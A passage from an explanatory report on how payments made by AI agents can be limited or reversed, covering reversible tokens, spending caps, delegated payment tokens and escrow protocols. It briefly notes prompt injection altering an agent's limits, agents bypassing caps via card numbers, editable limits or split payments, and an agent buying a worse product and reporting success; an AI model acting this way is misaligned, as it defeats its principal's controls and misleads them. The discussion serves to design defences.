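Suppose an agent pays $300 in USDC to the wrong freelancer. The principal could write to the freelancer and ask for the money back, and the freelancer might well return it. If the freelancer doesn't reply, none of the other remedies is likely to help.

Validators won't hold a vote over a $300 mistake. The Sui vote concerned $162 million, and validators had to weigh that sum against the damage to their blockchain's reputation for not interfering with people's money. If they intervened in ordinary mistakes, they would also have to decide who was telling the truth in thousands of small disputes, and users would pay for the mediation that Nakamoto wanted to avoid.

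Circle could freeze $300 as easily as $3 million, but it would need a reason. The agent signed the payment with the correct key, and the freelancer didn't steal anything. The principal might also have received the work and be lying about it. An exchange would have the same difficulty, and the money might be gone by the time it read the complaint, because on a fast blockchain the freelancer can spend the $300 seconds after receiving it.

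Police involvement and public attention also depend on the amount. The people who identified the Bankr attacker were trying to recover well over $100,000, and few would do the same work for $300. The principal will probably recover none of a $300 payment unless the recipient cooperates, so nearly all of it counts towards ρ.

### Tokens with a dispute window

In 2018 Vitalik Buterin, Ethereum's co-founder, suggested that someone should issue a "Reversible Ether" whose transfers a group could undo within a few days. Wang and colleagues, at Stanford, worked out how such a token could function and built a prototype. ERC-20 is the usual standard for tokens on Ethereum, and their reversible version is called ERC-20R. A dispute would go as follows:

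1. The payer asks for a freeze, links to evidence and puts down a deposit. The transfer must fall within the dispute window, for example four days.
2. The system randomly selects judges from a large pool, for example twelve of them. They decide within a day or two whether to freeze the tokens.
3. If they agree to the freeze, both sides present evidence in a trial that may take weeks or months.
4. The judges either return the tokens to the payer or release them to whoever holds them.

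A payer whose request for a freeze failed would lose the deposit. If the judges granted the freeze but the payer lost the trial, the deposit could compensate the other side. The judges would receive the same fee however they voted. Their identities would stay secret until they had all voted, so that a party wouldn't know whom to bribe.

The hardest technical problem is tracing stolen tokens after the thief has sent them to other accounts. Suppose a thief takes 1,000 tokens, keeps 500 and sends 250 to each of two other accounts. The program freezes the 500 the thief kept, then follows the rest to the other two accounts and freezes them there. If one of those accounts belongs to an honest exchange, the exchange can't use 250 of its tokens. When an account holds a mix of stolen tokens and its own, the program starts with the account's most recent outgoing payment and works backwards. Wang and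 colleagues accept that this may seem unfair to the latest recipient, but argue that no other division would be more correct, since nobody can tell which of the mixed tokens were stolen.

The main objection is that a recipient can't rely on reversible money right away. If Alice wants to exchange reversible tokens for Bob's ordinary ETH, Bob has to wait four days before handing over the ETH, because an earlier owner might reclaim the tokens in that time. A merchant who ships goods as soon as the payment arrives risks having the payment reclaimed.

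Wang and colleagues reply that each account can keep two balances, one for recent tokens and one for tokens whose reversal window has passed. If Alice pays Bob from her older balance, no earlier owner can take the tokens back from him, and he can complete the exchange at once. When both sides use reversible tokens, they don't have to wait either, because if one transfer is reversed, the other party can ask for the matching reversal. Wang and colleagues call reversibility "viral" because once a few important tokens have it, other issuers would have an incentive to add it to avoid delays.

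This answers the objection only in part. Older tokens protect Bob from previous owners, but Alice can still dispute the payment. Bob then has to convince the judges that he kept his side of the bargain. That may be easy for an exchange with a public record of the trade. It would be harder for someone who sold an agent 50 cents' worth of data, and a matching reversal can't take back data the agent has already received. Sellers who dislike disputes could also have an incentive to refuse reversible tokens as long as ordinary ones are available.

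The design also probably wouldn't help much with the $300 mistake. The window is long enough for an attentive principal but not for one who checks the account once a month. Even if the principal wins, the judges' fees come out of the payer's deposit. If twelve judges charged $20 each, the principal would pay $240 to recover $300. The request is also supposed to include evidence that the transfer was unauthorized, which is hard to provide when the principal gave the agent the key. Wang and colleagues do want to help with accidents, and they mention a blockchain community that lost $36 million because of a typo in an address. But the judges would need a rule for deciding when a payment that somebody did sign counts as a mistake.

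A simpler design delays the payment and lets the owner cancel it. Reversecoin, a 2015 project that Wang and colleagues describe, gave each account a second pair of keys, kept offline. The owner could use these to reverse a pending payment or confirm it immediately. This would suit agents quite well, since the agent could hold the ordinary key and the principal the offline one. But the recipient would still have to wait, and a fraudster might trick the principal into confirming.

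Circle has considered something closer to a card refund. Its president, Heath Tarbert, told the *Financial Times* that there is "an inherent tension" between transferring money immediately and making the transfer irrevocable. He suggested that fraudulent transfers might be reversible to some degree if all the parties agree, according to Unlock Blockchain. A second layer would make a payment in the opposite direction, and Arc, Circle's blockchain, would not roll back the original transfer.

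If the parties agree in advance, as merchants do when they accept cards, the arrangement could bind a recipient who later refuses to pay. It is only a voluntary refund if they have to agree after the dispute begins. Arc was still in testing when Tarbert spoke, but Circle's *Release notes* (2026) mention its main network in September.

Circle has also published code for a different approach, the *Refund Protocol* (2025), which Kaili Wang of the Stanford team helped develop. It holds a stablecoin payment in escrow for a set period before the recipient can withdraw it. This avoids taking money back from someone who has already received it, but it works only if both the payer and the recipient use the escrow from the start.

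### Why agents get these wallets anyway

Opening a bank account requires proof of identity, which software doesn't have. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A402* that blockchains suit agents because ownership depends on a key, not a legal identity. An agent can pay a service it has never dealt with, without an account or a contract. Participants at the Clifford Chance roundtable noted that software can create millions of wallets in seconds, which is a large advantage for a developer who wants an agent to start buying data right away. But because wallets aren't tied to a legal identity, the payer may have no idea who received the money, which makes mistakes harder to correct.

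Agents also make payments too small for cards. Li and colleagues report that x402, a protocol for paying websites in cryptocurrency, handled more than 100 million payments totalling $24 million in its first seven months, an average of at most 24 cents. According to the Clifford Chance notes, volumes later fell considerably, which raised the question of whether incentives had inflated the early figures above real demand.

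Li and colleagues point out that transaction fees can make very small payments uneconomical if each is recorded on the blockchain separately. Circle avoids this by settling payments in batches, and it advertises transfers as small as a millionth of a dollar.

Blockchains also operate day and night, which suits software that may need to pay at any hour. Instant bank payment systems can do the same, and participants at the roundtable disagreed about whether agents need stablecoins. Some thought banks could make ordinary money easier for software to control, and saw clearer advantages for stablecoins in cross-border payments.

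Finality is easy to accept for a 24-cent payment, since losing the money hardly matters and any dispute would cost more. But the key used to sign that payment can also be used to transfer the entire balance, unless something outside the agent prevents it.

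## How spending caps limit what an agent can lose

A spending cap is an enforced limit on how much an agent can pay. It doesn't bring back money that has gone to the wrong place, but it limits how much can go there. Caps therefore matter most on rails where recovery is unlikely, such as most cryptocurrency transfers. A principal can combine several kinds of limit:

| Limit | What it does | What it still allows |
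|---|---|---|
| Per transaction | Blocks any single payment above a set amount | Any number of smaller payments |
| Per period | Blocks payments once the total for the day, week or month reaches the cap | Spending the whole allowance at once, and again after the reset |
| Approved payees or categories | Blocks payments to anyone else | Wrong purchases from approved merchants |
| Expiry | Ends the agent's permission at a set time | Any permitted payment before then |
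| Human approval | Holds payments above a threshold until a person agrees | Smaller payments, and larger ones approved carelessly |
| Prepaid balance | Gives the agent a separate sum and no credit | Losing the whole sum |

Visa and OpenAI announced in June 2026 that agents in ChatGPT would be able to pay with Visa cards. The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay* reports that the user sets spending caps, approval thresholds and merchant restrictions. According to Global News, the agent can pay only merchants that OpenAI has approved, so the user doesn't fully control the list of payees.

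### Who enforces the limit

Writing "never spend more than $100 a day" in an agent's prompt does not cap its spending. The language model processes that instruction along with web pages, emails and messages from sellers, and all of them influence what it does next. The agent may obey the limit almost every time, but a prompt injection could make it act as if the limit had changed, or it could lose track of its spending, as Lobstar Wilde lost track of what it owned when its session crashed. Participants at the Clifford Chance roundtable also pointed to evidence of AI systems testing the boundaries of their instructions in pursuit of a goal. A limit in the prompt therefore tends to fail when the agent's judgement fails, which is when the principal needs the limit.

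Persuasion can't override a spending rule in the agent's software, but the rule works only if the agent has no other way to pay. An agent that can see the card number may be able to bypass the rule by entering the number on a shop's website, and one that can edit files on the computer where the rule is stored may be able to change the limit.

A wallet company, card issuer or card network can enforce a limit from outside the agent. Visa says it enforces the spending limits, merchant category restrictions and approval requirements that users set. On a blockchain, a smart contract (a program that the network's computers run) can also enforce a limit. *Spend Permissions*, a guide from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, compares such a contract with policies that Coinbase checks on its own secure hardware. The contract covers only token spending on Ethereum-compatible blockchains. Coinbase's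 policies cover any kind of transaction, including on Solana, but only for accounts in the developer's own Coinbase project, and the principal has to rely on Coinbase to apply them.

### The delegated payment token

The Agentic Commerce Protocol is a standard for letting AI agents check out at online shops. It uses a token, an identifier that stands in for the buyer's card and works only within stated limits. OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec* describes four steps:

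1. The buyer chooses a payment method at checkout and saves it in ChatGPT.
2. OpenAI sends the card details and the limits to the shop's payment provider, the company that processes its card payments.
3. The provider returns a token tied to those limits.
4. OpenAI passes the token to the shop, which uses it to charge the buyer.

OpenAI has since withdrawn Instant Checkout, its pilot for buying inside ChatGPT. Fortune (2026) reports that merchants thought its 4% fee was too high. But payment companies including Stripe, Adyen and Worldpay have documented their own versions of the token, some as previews.

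The Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Delegate payment*, a reference for developers, requires every token to have a maximum amount, a currency, a merchant, a checkout session and an expiry time. It also requires a reason, which can currently only be "one_time". For headphones that cost $86 with delivery, the token might let one shop charge up to $86 for one checkout within the next hour.

The payment provider enforces these limits. Adyen's *Agentic Payments integration with ACP checkout flow* says that nobody can use the token at an unauthorized merchant, for a different session, above the maximum or after it expires. Worldpay compares the requested charge with the stored limits before it authorizes the payment. According to Stripe's *The Shared Payment Issued Token object*, the token also records how much the seller has captured, and reaching the limit deactivates it.

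A payment token with a spending cap protects the buyer well against a shop that tries to overcharge or anyone who steals the token, but much less against a mistake by the agent. Stripe's *Process payment credentials from an agent* explains that the agent sets the maximum to match the transaction total. If the agent chose headphones for $860 instead of $86, the maximum would be $860 and the payment would pass every check. The buyer would have to notice the price when approving the purchase.

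The token also has no field for a daily or monthly budget, so an agent that bought unwanted headphones every morning could get a new, valid token each time. The principal needs to set a budget elsewhere, such as in the card issuer's controls or in a signed mandate.

A simple programming mistake can also make the maximum wrong. The protocol counts money in a currency's smallest unit, so $100 is written as 10,000 and ¥100 as 100. If a developer's code multiplied every price by 100, an ¥8,000 purchase would get a maximum of ¥800,000. The agent might still pay the correct price, but the token would offer little protection against an overcharge.

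The agentic tokens from Visa and Mastercard are broader. American Banker's *Stripe advances security for agentic commerce* reports that an agent can use one with many sellers, within the customer's stated intent. This suits an agent that shops around, since it doesn't need a new token for every checkout. But if the stated intent is as loose as "buy office supplies", the token's other limits matter more.

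### A limited key to a smart-contract wallet

A smart-contract wallet avoids giving the agent a key to the whole balance. A program controls the money and can give another key much less power. Alchemy, which sells such wallets, recommends that the agent never hold the owner's key. Coinbase's Spend Permissions work this way. To let an agent take up to $100 a day, the principal would use them as follows:

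1. The principal signs a permission that names the agent's address, the token (here USDC), an allowance of 100, a period of one day, and a start and end time.
2. The agent uses its own key to request, for example, 40 USDC.
3. The contract checks that the request comes from the named address, that the permission is valid, and that the day's total would stay within 100.
4. If so, it moves 40 USDC from the principal's wallet to the agent's address. The agent can take another 60 that day.
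5. When the next period begins, the agent can again take up to 100.

The principal can revoke the permission at any time, and Base, whose blockchain supports the contract, specifies that revocation is permanent. But revocation doesn't return money the agent has already taken. A thief who stole the agent's key could take anything at the agent's address, plus the remaining allowance each day until the principal noticed. The cap wouldn't limit a thief who stole the owner's key.

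The contract transfers the tokens to the agent itself, so this permission does not restrict whom the agent pays. Other designs do restrict this. zarpay's *Spending Limits* describes a shared vault whose limits also specify the allowed recipients, and ZeroDev sells wallets with limited keys that can call only approved contracts. Alchemy adds a limit on gas, the fee for processing a transaction. Without this limit, an agent could waste money on fees even if it paid the right people.

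Because the money first moves to the agent's address, a daily cap also doesn't limit the size of a single payment. An agent that takes $100 a day for 30 days and spends nothing will hold $3,000, which it could send to a stranger all at once. The balance can build up by accident, because Base's code draws whatever remains of the allowance if the developer leaves out the amount. A principal who wants to keep ρ, the harm from one bad decision, close to $100 also has to limit the agent's own balance or its individual payments.

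The cap also depends on the contract having no serious bugs. In Base's tutorial *Create Onchain Subscription Payments with Spend Permissions*, the contract can move money because it becomes an owner of the user's wallet, so a flaw in it could expose much more than $100 a day. The attacker who robbed The DAO exploited a flaw of this general kind.

### How much money a daily cap leaves exposed

The most that a group of agents can spend before someone stops them is roughly

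E = N × C × k

where N is the number of agents, C is the daily cap on each, and k is the number of days until someone stops them. This k is Christiano's latency, measured in days instead of decisions. Once a daily cap applies to all of an agent's payments, it no longer matters much whether the agent makes two payments a day or 2,400.

An agent with a cap of $100 a day can spend $100 if its principal notices a problem after one day, and $3,000 if the principal notices after 30 days. If 10,000 agents with the same cap share a fault and nobody stops them for 30 days, they can spend $30 million. Each principal loses at most $3,000, so the agent provider may learn the size of the problem only by adding up the complaints.

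E is an upper limit on losses and doesn't predict how much an agent will lose. It includes money spent on good purchases and doesn't subtract refunds or chargebacks. A faulty agent might waste only $5 a day, or it might reach its cap every morning.

An agent can lose slightly more than a daily cap suggests. If a $100 allowance resets at a fixed time each day, the agent can spend $100 just before the reset and another $100 just after. Longer periods make this worse. A cap of $3,000 a month allows about the same total as $100 a day, but the agent could spend all of it in the first hour, and noticing the problem later that day would save nothing that month.

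Halving either C or k halves the exposure, but a smaller C also blocks useful purchases. Reducing k requires someone to monitor the payments. When a seller uses a token, Stripe notifies the agent's side, which can then tell the buyer about the payment. Global News reports that the Visa system will include notifications and human oversight during its beta. These measures reduce k only if the buyer reads the notifications and knows how to stop the agent.

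A prepaid balance limits the loss even if nobody is watching. An agent that has $500 and spends its full cap of $100 a day runs out after five days, so the 10,000 faulty agents could spend at most $5 million instead of $30 million. Automatic top-ups remove this protection. Base has a feature that refills an agent's separate account from the main one and can skip the approval prompts. When this feature is on, the effective limit is the refill allowance rather than the prepaid balance.

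### How losses grow while every cap works

A cap can work as designed while the principal loses much more than expected. Many small payments can get past an approval threshold, just as they can get past a limit on each payment. If the principal must approve anything above $200, an agent can still make forty payments of $150, a total of $6,000, without asking once. The Clifford Chance participants expected lawsuits soon over agents that incur large expenses in legitimate pursuit of a user's goal, and thought developers could design controls to prevent this. A cap on the total for a period is the obvious control, but somebody has to define the period. PYMNTS's *Coinbase Debuts Crypto Wallet Infrastructure for AI Agents* describes wallets with a maximum per session. If an agent can start a new session by itself, perhaps after a crash, that maximum may do little to limit its total spending.

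Separate credentials can also have separate caps. An agent with a virtual card, a stablecoin allowance and a shop account, each limited to $100 a day, can spend $300 a day. The same problem can arise within one system. Coinbase's software adds a random value to each permission so that two with identical terms are treated as different. A principal who signed the same request twice, perhaps because the first attempt seemed to have failed, might give the agent twice the intended allowance. N in the formula should therefore be the number of separately capped credentials, not the number of agents.

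A spending cap set in cryptocurrency can change in dollar value without anyone editing it. Base's subscription tutorial converts the price of a customer's shopping cart, less a 15% discount, into ETH, and the customer signs a monthly allowance for that amount. With ETH at $2,500, a payment of $85 becomes an allowance of 0.034 ETH. If the price of ETH doubles, the seller can collect $170 a month under the same permission. The allowance covers only $42.50 if the price halves, which is too little to pay for the subscription. An allowance in a dollar stablecoin mostly avoids this, as long as the stablecoin keeps its value.

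A payment cap doesn't limit the obligations an agent can take on. An agent might accept a $5 trial that renews at $60 a month. The first payment would be well within its limit, but the seller can still demand the next $60 even if the token has expired. Stripe's tokens can also record that the seller intends to save the payment method, so the seller's access to it can outlast the token. The option Stripe documents is for later purchases with the customer present, so it doesn't let the seller charge whenever it likes.

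Credit makes the gap larger. Digital Commerce 360 (2026) reports that Affirm and Klarna, which lend shoppers money to pay in instalments, are adopting Stripe's tokens. An agent could buy a $900 laptop and leave its principal with twelve payments of $75. The full $900 would count towards a limit on the purchase price, but only $75 would count towards a limit on what leaves the bank account each month. Usage bills can cause a similar problem. Lago, a billing software company, lets businesses charge customers' invoices to a capped token. If the token allows $100 and the agent has used $400 worth of a service, the cap blocks the charge, but the customer may still owe the full $400.

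Anyone who wants to limit an agent's debts as well as its payments has to restrict what it can agree to. Blocking subscriptions, credit and services that charge by use would remove most of the risk of debt, but it would also rule out many of the things companies want agents to buy.

### How carefully people approve requests

Human approval is supposed to catch bad purchases that stay within every numerical limit. Nobody seems to have published figures on the caps people choose for paying agents or how carefully they review payments. The closest evidence comes from programming. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that people approve 97% of the requests the company's coding agent makes for permission to run a command.

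Most of the commands were probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. During each session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

These results may be too pessimistic for payments. The testers worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects, so they had little to lose. A price and a shop's name are also easier to judge than a computer command. Anthropic published the figures to justify replacing most of these requests with an automatic check, so it had an interest in showing that people review them badly. Still, the decline over a session is a good reason not to ask for approval too often, because an important request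 may arrive after fifty trivial ones.

People also turn off permission requests. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point bypassed them or told the program not to ask again about terminal commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with them turned off. A principal whose agent makes payments could similarly raise the approval threshold from $50 to $500 after approving twenty orders of printer paper, without having decided that the agent deserved more trust.

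A higher threshold is sometimes the right choice from the start. If an agent makes 60 payments a month and only ten exceed $50, a $50 threshold leads to ten requests, which a person might read. A daily cap can limit losses from the other fifty. It may also help for the agent to show its principal a whole plan, such as a list of five purchases totaling $430, before buying anything. Users of Anthropic's coding agent rejected 39% of its plans, compared with 3% of its individual permission requests. Some of those rejections were probably about quality rather than safety, but the difference suggests that people read plans more closely.

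### The cost of a rigid cap

A limit with no exceptions will also block purchases that the principal would have wanted. In the roundtable's example of a £202 product and a £200 limit, the consumer might have been willing to pay £240. Refusing the purchase would then avoid £2 of overspending, but the consumer would miss a product worth £38 more to them than its price. The agent might then buy a worse product for £195 and report success.

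Raising a £200 cap to £220 would allow a £202 purchase, but the same problem would arise with a product that costs £221. The agent might also find a way around the cap. If the £202 consists of £185 for the product and £17 for delivery, the agent could pay for them separately and stay under a £200 limit per transaction. A model trying to complete its task might treat this as a sensible solution, and the consumer might even agree, but the cap would no longer limit spending in the way the consumer expected.

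A better arrangement is to add up all payments for the order, ask the consumer about any total between £200 and £220, and block anything higher. The consumer can then decide whether the extra £2 is worth paying. This doesn't work as well for an agent that shops overnight, since the offer may be gone by morning. The participants worried more generally that consumers would end up with standard, pre-set instructions that greatly limit what an agent can do for them.

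## How escrow and delayed capture hold money back

A spending cap limits how much an agent can pay, but a payment within the cap can still go to a seller who never delivers. Escrow deals with this by taking the money out of the buyer's control and releasing it to the seller only after the seller meets some condition, such as shipping the goods. If the seller fails, the buyer gets the money back without anyone having to reverse a final payment.

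A card hold already does part of what escrow does. Until the shop captures the payment, it hasn't received any money, so it has nothing to return if it can't deliver. Unlike in escrow, the money stays with the issuer and the shop itself decides when to capture it. Card networks can tolerate the shop's control because the cardholder can demand a chargeback later. Nobody can force a chargeback on a blockchain, so it matters much more who decides to capture the payment and on what evidence.

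### The Commerce Payments Protocol

In 2025 Coinbase and the e-commerce company Shopify released a version of authorization and capture for stablecoins. Base's *Commerce Payments Protocol* explains that direct transfers suit shops badly because stock can sell out between checkout and payment, the tax due can change, and a customer may cancel part of an order. After a direct transfer, the shop would have to correct each of these with a refund.

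In the protocol, a smart contract holds the money between the buyer and the seller. A third party, the operator, submits the transactions and pays the blockchain's fees, so the buyer only has to sign. Coinbase offers this as a service, but anyone can act as an operator. The contract allows six operations:

| Operation | What happens to the money | Who starts it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorize | It moves from the buyer into escrow | Operator, with the buyer's signature | Before the signed approval expires |
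| Capture | It moves from escrow to the seller, all at once or in parts | Operator | Before the authorization expires |
| Charge | It moves from the buyer to the seller in one transaction | Operator, with the buyer's signature | Before the signed approval expires |
| Void | Everything not yet captured returns to the buyer | Operator | At any time, once per payment |
| Reclaim | Everything not yet captured returns to the buyer | Buyer | Only after the authorization expires |
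| Refund | Captured money returns to the buyer | Operator | Before the refund deadline |

Suppose an agent orders a $90 lamp and a $60 chair, and $150 goes into escrow. The operator captures $90 when the lamp ships. If the shop then can't supply the chair, the operator voids the rest and the buyer gets $60 back. If the operator goes out of business before doing so, the buyer can reclaim the $60 once the authorization expires.

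The contract limits what an operator can do. The buyer signs a fingerprint of the payment's details, including the seller's address, the maximum amount and the deadlines. If any detail changes, the fingerprint no longer matches, so an operator can't redirect the money to itself. An operator also can't lock the money up forever or touch payments that another operator manages.

Buyers still have to trust the operator, although Base writes that users should not have to trust any operator. None of the six operations checks whether the goods arrived, so the contract would let an operator working with a dishonest seller capture the $150 immediately.

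A refund after capture also protects the buyer much less than a void before it. Base's *Refund a Payment* points out that captured money has already left escrow, so a refund has to come from another source, such as the operator's own funds. The contract ensures that a refund goes to the original payer and doesn't exceed the captured amount, but it can't guarantee that anyone has the money to pay it.

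### A hotel booking with three deadlines

The seller's booking or stock system usually runs on its own timing, and the Commerce Payments Protocol has no rules for coordinating it with the escrow. Mohammadkhani, Khekade and Kakkad (2026) propose such rules in *Agentic Settlement Protocol*. All three work for XDC AI, which developed the design and would be the operator in its first deployment. Their draft of 31 August 2026 reports no measurements and argues for safety only informally, so it is not yet known how well the design works. The company plans to test it with thousands of purchases that include deliberate faults.

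Suppose an agent uses this protocol to book a hotel room for $500. The draft covers airline tickets in more detail than hotels, but a hotel's system also offers a temporary hold, a confirmation, and cancellation under the rules of the chosen rate. The operator runs software, called the connector, that communicates with the hotel's system. The times in this example are invented.

1. At noon the agent asks for a price. The connector has the hotel's system hold a room until 12:30.
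2. The connector works out the deadlines, and the agent receives a signed offer that contains them along with the price and the refund rules.
3. The agent signs an authorization for that exact offer, and the operator moves $500 into escrow.
4. The connector instructs the hotel's system to confirm the room, and the system returns a confirmation number.
5. The operator captures the payment. At the draft's example fee of 1.5%, the hotel's share is $492.50.
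6. If the hotel can't confirm, the operator voids the payment. If the operator does nothing, the agent can reclaim the $500 after the escrow deadline.

The booking has three deadlines. The issuance deadline, t_issue, is the last moment at which the connector may instruct the hotel to confirm. At t_h the escrow expires and the buyer can reclaim the money. At t_e the hotel releases the room. They have to satisfy

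t_issue + M < t_h ≤ t_e − δ

where M is the capture margin, the time the operator needs to complete a capture:

M = T_s + T_i + T_f + δ

- T_s is the time between the operator's decision to capture and the moment it sends the transaction. The draft allows 60 seconds.
- T_i is the wait until a block includes the transaction, for which the draft allows 120 seconds.
- T_f is the time from inclusion to finality, which depends on the blockchain.
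- δ (delta) allows for clocks that disagree, by up to 30 seconds.

Mohammadkhani and colleagues put the total at under five minutes. If M is five minutes and the hotel releases the room at 12:30:00, the buyer must be able to reclaim the money by 12:29:30, so the connector has to stop confirming before 12:24:30.

Without the margin, the connector could keep confirming until 12:29:30, when the agent can reclaim the money. Suppose the hotel confirms at 12:29:00 and the operator sends the capture at once, but the blockchain takes two minutes to include it. The agent reclaims its $500 at 12:29:30, the capture fails, and the hotel has confirmed a room without being paid. With the margin, the capture for a room confirmed at 12:24 is final by 12:29, before the agent can reclaim the money. The second inequality prevents the opposite problem, in which the hotel releases the room at 12:30 but the buyer's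 money stays locked until 1:00.

Two rules enforce the issuance deadline. The connector does not confirm a booking after the deadline, even if the hotel is still holding the room, and the escrow contract rejects a capture if the evidence has a timestamp after the deadline. The second rule is weaker than it looks because the operator's own connector writes that timestamp.

The margin also doesn't include the hotel's response time. If the connector sends its instruction one second before the deadline and the hotel confirms three seconds later, the contract would apparently reject the capture even though the guest has a room. An operator could avoid this by no longer sending instructions a little before the deadline.

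Captures can still arrive late, for example if the operator's servers fail. The buyer then keeps the reclaimed money and the operator has to pay the hotel from its own funds, so the hotel depends on the operator being solvent. A larger M makes late captures rarer, but a seller whose system holds stock for less time than M can't use the escrow and has to take the payment in one step.

### Evidence of delivery

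When escrow pays "on delivery", someone has to establish that delivery happened. Mohammadkhani and colleagues assign each offer one of four levels of evidence, and the agent is given the level before it signs.

| Level | What releases the money | Whom the buyer has to trust | Time to object | Typical purchases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | An outcome that the blockchain can verify | Nobody beyond the blockchain and its programs | None | On-chain assets |
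| Data commitment | A receipt signed by the operator's connector | The operator and the seller's records | About 24 hours | Shipped orders, travel, confirmed appointments |
| Attested | A statement signed by the seller | The seller | About 72 hours | On-site services, custom orders |
| Subjective | The buyer's acceptance or an arbiter's ruling | The arbiter, if the parties disagree | Until the ruling | Freelance work |

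The hotel booking would use a data commitment. The operator puts a fingerprint of the receipt on the blockchain, which fixes what the connector claimed about the hotel's confirmation and when. This doesn't prove that the hotel confirmed anything, but the agent can check the confirmation number with the hotel. If no reservation exists, the signed receipt is evidence against the operator. Stronger proof would require the hotel to sign the receipt, but according to the draft, almost no booking system offers this today.

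With a data commitment or a seller's statement, the seller gets the money before the time to object runs out. A buyer who wins an objection therefore claims a refund from the seller's or the operator's funds. The subjective level is the only one where the money stays in escrow until the parties settle the matter.

The timing could be a problem for ordinary shopping, because the draft releases the money when the parcel ships. If the buyer then has 24 hours to object and the parcel takes three days, a buyer who receives an empty box finds out after the deadline and has to rely on the shop's returns policy. A hotel gets paid on confirmation, perhaps months before the stay. Under the draft's default, the escrow contract accepts refunds for 30 days or until the hotel's cancellation period ends, whichever is later. A guest who booked a non-refundable room in January and finds the hotel closed in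 June would have to rely on whatever legal rights exist outside the protocol.

For service appointments, the draft suggests taking a deposit on confirmation and the balance on completion. Hotels could do the same, although they would wait longer for most of the money.

### Arbiters and refunds for x402

In the basic x402 exchange, an agent pays a website as part of requesting something, with no stage at which the money can be held back, but several developers have added one. The x402 documentation now lists an option called auth-capture, which keeps refundable payments in escrow until someone captures, voids or refunds them. Coinbase's *Authorize a payment session with x402* describes a similar hold that the merchant can capture later.

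Other extensions add an arbiter, a person or program that decides disputes. One is x402r, which its developers describe on Product Hunt as holding payments in an escrow contract and using an independent arbiter. They argue that even where stablecoins are popular, people keep using cards because they trust the refunds. In *X402R&D*, an ETHGlobal hackathon project, "neutral agents" would decide disputes using fixed rules, evidence and automatic deadlines.

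Some purchases don't need an arbiter. Fortytwo's *x402Escrow* is meant for buying computation from AI models, where nobody knows the exact price in advance. The contract locks an amount of USDC at the start, charges the actual cost when the job is done and returns the rest. If nobody settles the job in time, the client can get everything back. This protects the client against a provider that disappears, but not against one that returns a useless answer and charges for it.

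An arbiter also introduces a risk. Circle warns against the simplest design, in which the arbiter holds the money in its own account and could steal it. A smart contract can prevent this theft by allowing payment only to the buyer or the seller, but it can't ensure that the arbiter chooses correctly between them.

Li and colleagues try to remove the arbiter for online services. They point out that under x402 a provider can take the payment and then withhold the result. In their design, A402, the payment carries an incomplete signature. A secret number completes it, and completing it reveals the number, which lets the system tie collecting the payment to delivering the result. The provider's software runs on trusted hardware, a protected part of a processor that can prove which program it is running, so the provider can't claim the money without doing the work. Their prototype handled requests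 in about 350 milliseconds.

The design depends on the hardware's protection remaining unbroken, and it can't confirm that a hotel room exists. It guarantees only that the service carried out the request it received, so an agent that mistakenly requests weather data for the wrong city still receives that data and pays for it.

### Escrowed payments in actual use

There is little evidence on how often agents use escrow. The best comes from *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026), which studied ERC-8004, a public registry that gives agents an identity and lets others leave feedback about them. The paper uses the registry's records on three blockchains, from the launch in early 2026 until 13 May.

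The blockchain Base had 122,798 feedback records. Only 669 of them named an x402 payment that the researchers could trace, and in 668 of these the money went to one escrow contract. It belongs to the Agent Commerce Protocol, a marketplace where agents hire each other, which is unrelated to the similarly named checkout standard that OpenAI uses. A job there goes through these stages:

1. The client creates a job that names the provider and, if the client wants one, an evaluator.
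2. The client's x402 payment goes into the shared escrow contract.
3. The provider does the work, and the evaluator may check it.
4. If the job succeeds, the contract pays the provider, less fees for the platform and the evaluator. If it fails or expires, the client gets the money back.

The 668 payments aren't evidence that nearly all x402 payments go through escrow, because they come from one marketplace that puts every job in escrow. They are also only the payments that somebody mentioned in feedback, about half a percent of the records on Base. Xiong and colleagues flagged 92.6% of the Base records with proof of payment as probably coming from coordinated accounts, because the reviewers' wallets got their first money from a common source. A shared source doesn't prove coordination, but many of these jobs may not have been real purchases. The escrow figure also counts deposits, so it doesn't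 measure how often clients got their money back.

Escrow also made sellers' records harder to check. A deposit carries no job number, and the marketplace pays providers at addresses other than the wallets they list in the registry. An outsider therefore can't reliably connect an escrowed payment to a particular agent, so a buyer can't use these payments to find out whether that agent usually delivers.

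### When the seller delivers what the agent ordered

Suppose the agent books the hotel for 14 June, but its principal is travelling on 14 July. The hotel confirms the room, the connector's receipt is accurate, and the operator captures the payment on time. This meets every condition for releasing the money because the conditions, like the rules on card disputes, cover the seller's conduct and not the agent's mistakes. An arbiter who compared the order with the booking would have to decide for the hotel.

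A right to cancel helps here. If the rate allows free cancellation until two days before arrival, the agent can cancel by then, the hotel's system calculates a full refund, and the operator pays it. This protection comes from the hotel's terms, so a guest who paid by card would have it too. The escrow system only makes it more likely that the money is there to refund.

The parties could instead build a cancellation period into the escrow, which the Commerce Payments Protocol would allow. The operator would wait 24 hours before capturing the payment and void it if the buyer asked. Base suggests that a smart contract could act as the operator and hand some of its powers back to the buyer, so the buyer would not have to depend on a company's goodwill.

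The holding period has to be longer than the time the principal takes to notice a mistake. If a principal notices 70% of wrong bookings within a day and 90% within three days, a wrong $500 booking costs $150 on average with a one-day period and $50 with a three-day one. A principal who looks only at the monthly statement gains almost nothing from either period.

Sellers would have reason to object. Under the three-deadline rule, the operator can delay capture until tomorrow only if the hotel holds the room until then, and on a busy weekend the hotel could have sold it to someone else. A seller of data has a worse problem, because a buyer could read the data and then cancel. Cancellation periods therefore suit unshipped goods and easily resold bookings, but not most of what agents buy from other software.

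Deception can also get past escrow. A thief who persuades an agent to order from his fake shop may meet a weak condition for release, for example by posting an empty box to get a tracking number. If the seller's word is enough to release the money, he only has to lie. The draft requires operators to verify sellers' businesses, which should stop some of these thieves. Escrow doesn't help when an agent gives money away, as Lobstar Wilde did, because a gift has no delivery to wait for.

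Where accepting work is a subjective judgement, an agent may both choose the freelancer and accept the finished work on its principal's behalf. If it has misunderstood the assignment, it will probably approve the wrong work as well.

### What escrow costs

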